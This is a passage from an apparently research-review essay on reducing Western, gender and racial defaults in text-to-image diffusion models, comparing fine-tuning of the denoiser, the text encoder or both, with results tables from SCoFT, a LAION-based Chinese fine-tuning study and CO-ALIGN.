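If the encoder-only copy failed, that would be informative for the same reason. The encoder gives the same vectors for "a house" every time, and the denoiser has to turn them into a mix of houses from different seeds. If "a house in Nigeria" gave convincing Nigerian houses but no set of vectors produced that mix, the obstacle would lie in how the denoiser responds to text. The researcher would first have to rule out poor training, for example by showing that the same procedure can balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of doctors.

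### Training the denoiser on pictures from five countries

In *SCoFT* (2024), Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures that people had chosen to represent their own culture. For each of China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria, they recruited at least five people who had lived in that country for five years or more. Each person contributed 20 to 30 pictures, either their own photographs or images from Google searches, and wrote the captions.

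The resulting collection, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), has 134 to 189 pictures for each of these countries. The pictures cover nine subjects, including architecture, clothing, food and festivals, and show both traditional and modern life.

The researchers froze the text encoder and applied LoRA only to the denoiser. Training for each country took 3,000 steps, or about two and a half hours on one GPU. A generator trained on so few pictures tends to reproduce them, so a penalty keeps the denoiser's noise estimate for the detailed human caption close to its estimate for a plainer caption written by a program.

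The self-contrastive part of the method uses the generator's own mistakes. For a Korean photograph, the original Stable Diffusion draws pictures with the same layout from the program's caption followed by "in Korea". These serve as bad examples and the photograph as the good one. The generator in training then draws its own version, and training reduces

loss = max(D(new, good) − λ · D(new, bad) + m, 0)

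where D is the distance between two pictures in the features of an image network, λ sets the weight of the bad example, and m is a margin. With λ = 1, the loss reaches zero once the new picture is closer to the photograph than to the bad example by at least m. Because the two examples share a layout, much of what separates them is cultural detail.

Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the generator, shown in random order. They ranked the pictures from 1 (best) to 4 on how well they matched the description, how well they represented the culture, how stereotypical they were and how offensive they were. The table averages the four rankings.

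| Version | Average rank | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.05 | 0.813 |
| Fine-tuned, with the penalty against copying | 2.60 | 0.802 |
| Plus closeness to the good example | 2.33 | 0.800 |
| Plus distance from the bad example | 1.84 | 0.799 |

Every addition improved the human rankings and lowered the CLIP score, so an investigator who relied on CLIP would have picked the original generator. Participants in four of the five countries ranked the full method first, while those in India ranked it second, behind the version without bad examples.

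The improvement shows that CLIP's vectors were good enough for the denoiser to learn better pictures from them, but not that the denoiser had been the weaker part. Ma and colleagues improved pictures of Chinese subjects by changing the encoder and adding an adapter while keeping the denoiser frozen. Changes on either the encoder side or the denoiser side can therefore improve pictures of a named culture, just as changes on either side could balance gender.

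SCoFT mainly targets prompts that name a culture. The paper treats varied pictures for neutral prompts as a separate goal, which the method does not yet focus on. Its sample pictures for "a photo of a person" look more varied than the original generator's, but it reports no counts. Adapting the generator separately for each country also suits this goal poorly, because a generator trained only on Korean pictures might replace an American default with a Korean one.

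A researcher could turn CCUB into a test of the Western default by combining the five sets, removing the country names from the captions and training the three copies on the result. About 770 pictures should be enough for a first attempt, since SCoFT used fewer than 200 at a time. The five sets contain no Western pictures, so the researcher would have to add some to balance the mix.

### Choosing pictures from a larger collection

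Hand-picked pictures are scarce, so for *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues instead selected 300,000 pictures from the 143 million in the Chinese part of LAION. They machine-translated the captions into English and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the pictures and translated captions.

The selection was meant to remove bad translations. The researchers scored each translation by summing its similarities to the original caption, the picture, and a list of objects that a detector found in the picture. Including the object list lowers the score of a translation that leaves out an object, such as a teapot.

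For the test, GPT-4 wrote prompts about Chinese culture that were likely to cause mistakes, starting from examples such as a dragon dance at a restaurant opening. The full set, C3+, has 9,889 prompts, and annotators scored pictures for a sample of 500, called C3. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Training pictures | Cultural appropriateness | Requested objects present |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.61 | 3.66 |
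| 300,000 chosen at random | 4.22 | 4.27 |
| 300,000 chosen by CLIP similarity | 4.56 | 4.66 |
| 300,000 chosen by translation similarity | 4.61 | 4.68 |
| 300,000 chosen by the combined score | 4.71 | 4.74 |

Randomly chosen pictures alone produced more than half of the gain in cultural appropriateness, so exposure to Chinese material mattered at least as much as careful selection. Choosing by CLIP similarity worked better than choosing at random, but every candidate had a Chinese caption, so this result does not rule out that CLIP filtering favours Western pictures.

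The paper does not say whether the text encoder was frozen, so the result cannot count as evidence for either component. The prompts are also harder than ordinary ones for reasons unrelated to culture. They average 29 words and 11 objects, compared with 10 words and 4 objects in a sample of MS-COCO captions. Scores may therefore have improved partly because the model was fine-tuned on detailed captions.

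Even so, this generator might reveal more about the Western default than SCoFT's. People writing captions in Chinese for Chinese readers have little reason to mention China, so many of the translated captions probably have only "house" or "wedding". These would teach the generator to connect plain English nouns with Chinese pictures. The benchmark does not test this, because its prompts describe Chinese scenes. Comparing the original and fine-tuned generators' images for "a photo of a house" would show whether the default had changed.

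### Editing both components together

Mansi and colleagues argue that the text encoder and the denoiser are both at fault and that a repair has to change them together. They frame the dispute as a choice between query understanding, where the encoder adds associations that the user did not ask for, and model interpretation, where the denoiser's own visual concepts are skewed and would produce biased pictures however well the encoder encoded the prompt.

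The CO-ALIGN method (July 2026) represents each component as a graph, with concepts as points and links that measure how similar two concepts are. For the encoder, similarity is the cosine similarity of the averaged text vectors, and for the denoiser, it is how far two concepts depend on the same cross-attention weights. Training first changes the encoder to make "nurse" equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse", then adjusts the denoiser's cross-attention weights toward the same goal.

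The test of CO-ALIGN used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 500 pictures each of nurses, doctors, firefighters and receptionists. It covered gender, age and race, but not geography. The table compares CO-ALIGN with Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned encoder and with three methods that change only the denoiser. UCE edits the cross-attention matrices, while Latent Directions and DiffLens alter activations in the U-Net's narrowest layer. Imbalance is the distance from an even mix, and FID measures how much the pictures differ from real photographs of faces. Lower is better for both.

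| Method | Component changed | Gender imbalance | Race imbalance | FID (gender test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.564 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Encoder | 0.050 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 0.412 | 0.207 | 132.6 |
| Latent Directions | Denoiser | 0.305 | 0.175 | 129.4 |
| DiffLens | Denoiser | 0.046 | 0.401 | 112.8 |
| CO-ALIGN | Both | 0.032 | 0.043 | 98.9 |

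For gender, the original's score corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, the fine-tuned encoder's to 54 to 46, DiffLens's to 53 to 47 and CO-ALIGN's to 52 to 48. The paper's reported 30% improvement in fairness is the difference between DiffLens and CO-ALIGN, about one percentage point. CO-ALIGN's advantage is much larger for race.

The argument for changing both components is that editing only one leaves it mismatched with the other and produces incoherent pictures. To measure this, Mansi and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify each picture as showing a nurse, a male nurse, a female nurse or none of these, and counted "none" as incoherent. DebiasVL, the fine-tuned encoder, UCE and Latent Directions all produced many more incoherent pictures than the original generator. The paper plots these rates but doesn't print the numbers. It reports CO-ALIGN's rate as 88% below the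 original generator's in one passage and as comparable to it in another.

The discussion of incoherence omits DiffLens, the most important case. DiffLens changes only the denoiser, nearly matches CO-ALIGN on gender and has a better FID than the original. If its images are also coherent, then editing one component does not necessarily break its match with the other.

Each method in the table also has its own training objective, so the table compares methods more than components. The scores may not all come from the same experiment. Zaleska and colleagues list identical imbalances for the original generator, which suggests that both papers took them from an earlier benchmark.

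A fairer comparison would test CO-ALIGN's encoder stage alone, its denoiser stage alone, and both together. The paper shows sample pictures that are incoherent after the encoder stage and coherent again after the denoiser stage, but its results table includes only the finished version. The encoder stage also took only about five minutes to train on one GPU, while the denoiser stage took three hours.

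Incoherent pictures could mislead a study of houses by lowering the Western share without adding any non-Western houses. Suppose that a generator draws 90 Western and 10 other houses in every 100 pictures, and that editing the encoder turns 50 of the Western ones into shapes nobody would call a house. The Western share of the recognizable houses falls from 90% to 80%, but the number of other houses is still 10. The researcher therefore has to report the number of houses of each kind as well as the share.

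Applying CO-ALIGN to geography would also require a different target. It makes sense to train "nurse" to be equally similar to two genders, but making "house" equally similar to its version for every country would give Iceland as much weight as India. Equal similarity would not guarantee equal numbers of pictures for each country, since the denoiser can respond more strongly to some directions than to others. A researcher would have to choose the desired mix of countries first, perhaps from population figures, and then adjust the training until people counting the pictures found that mix.
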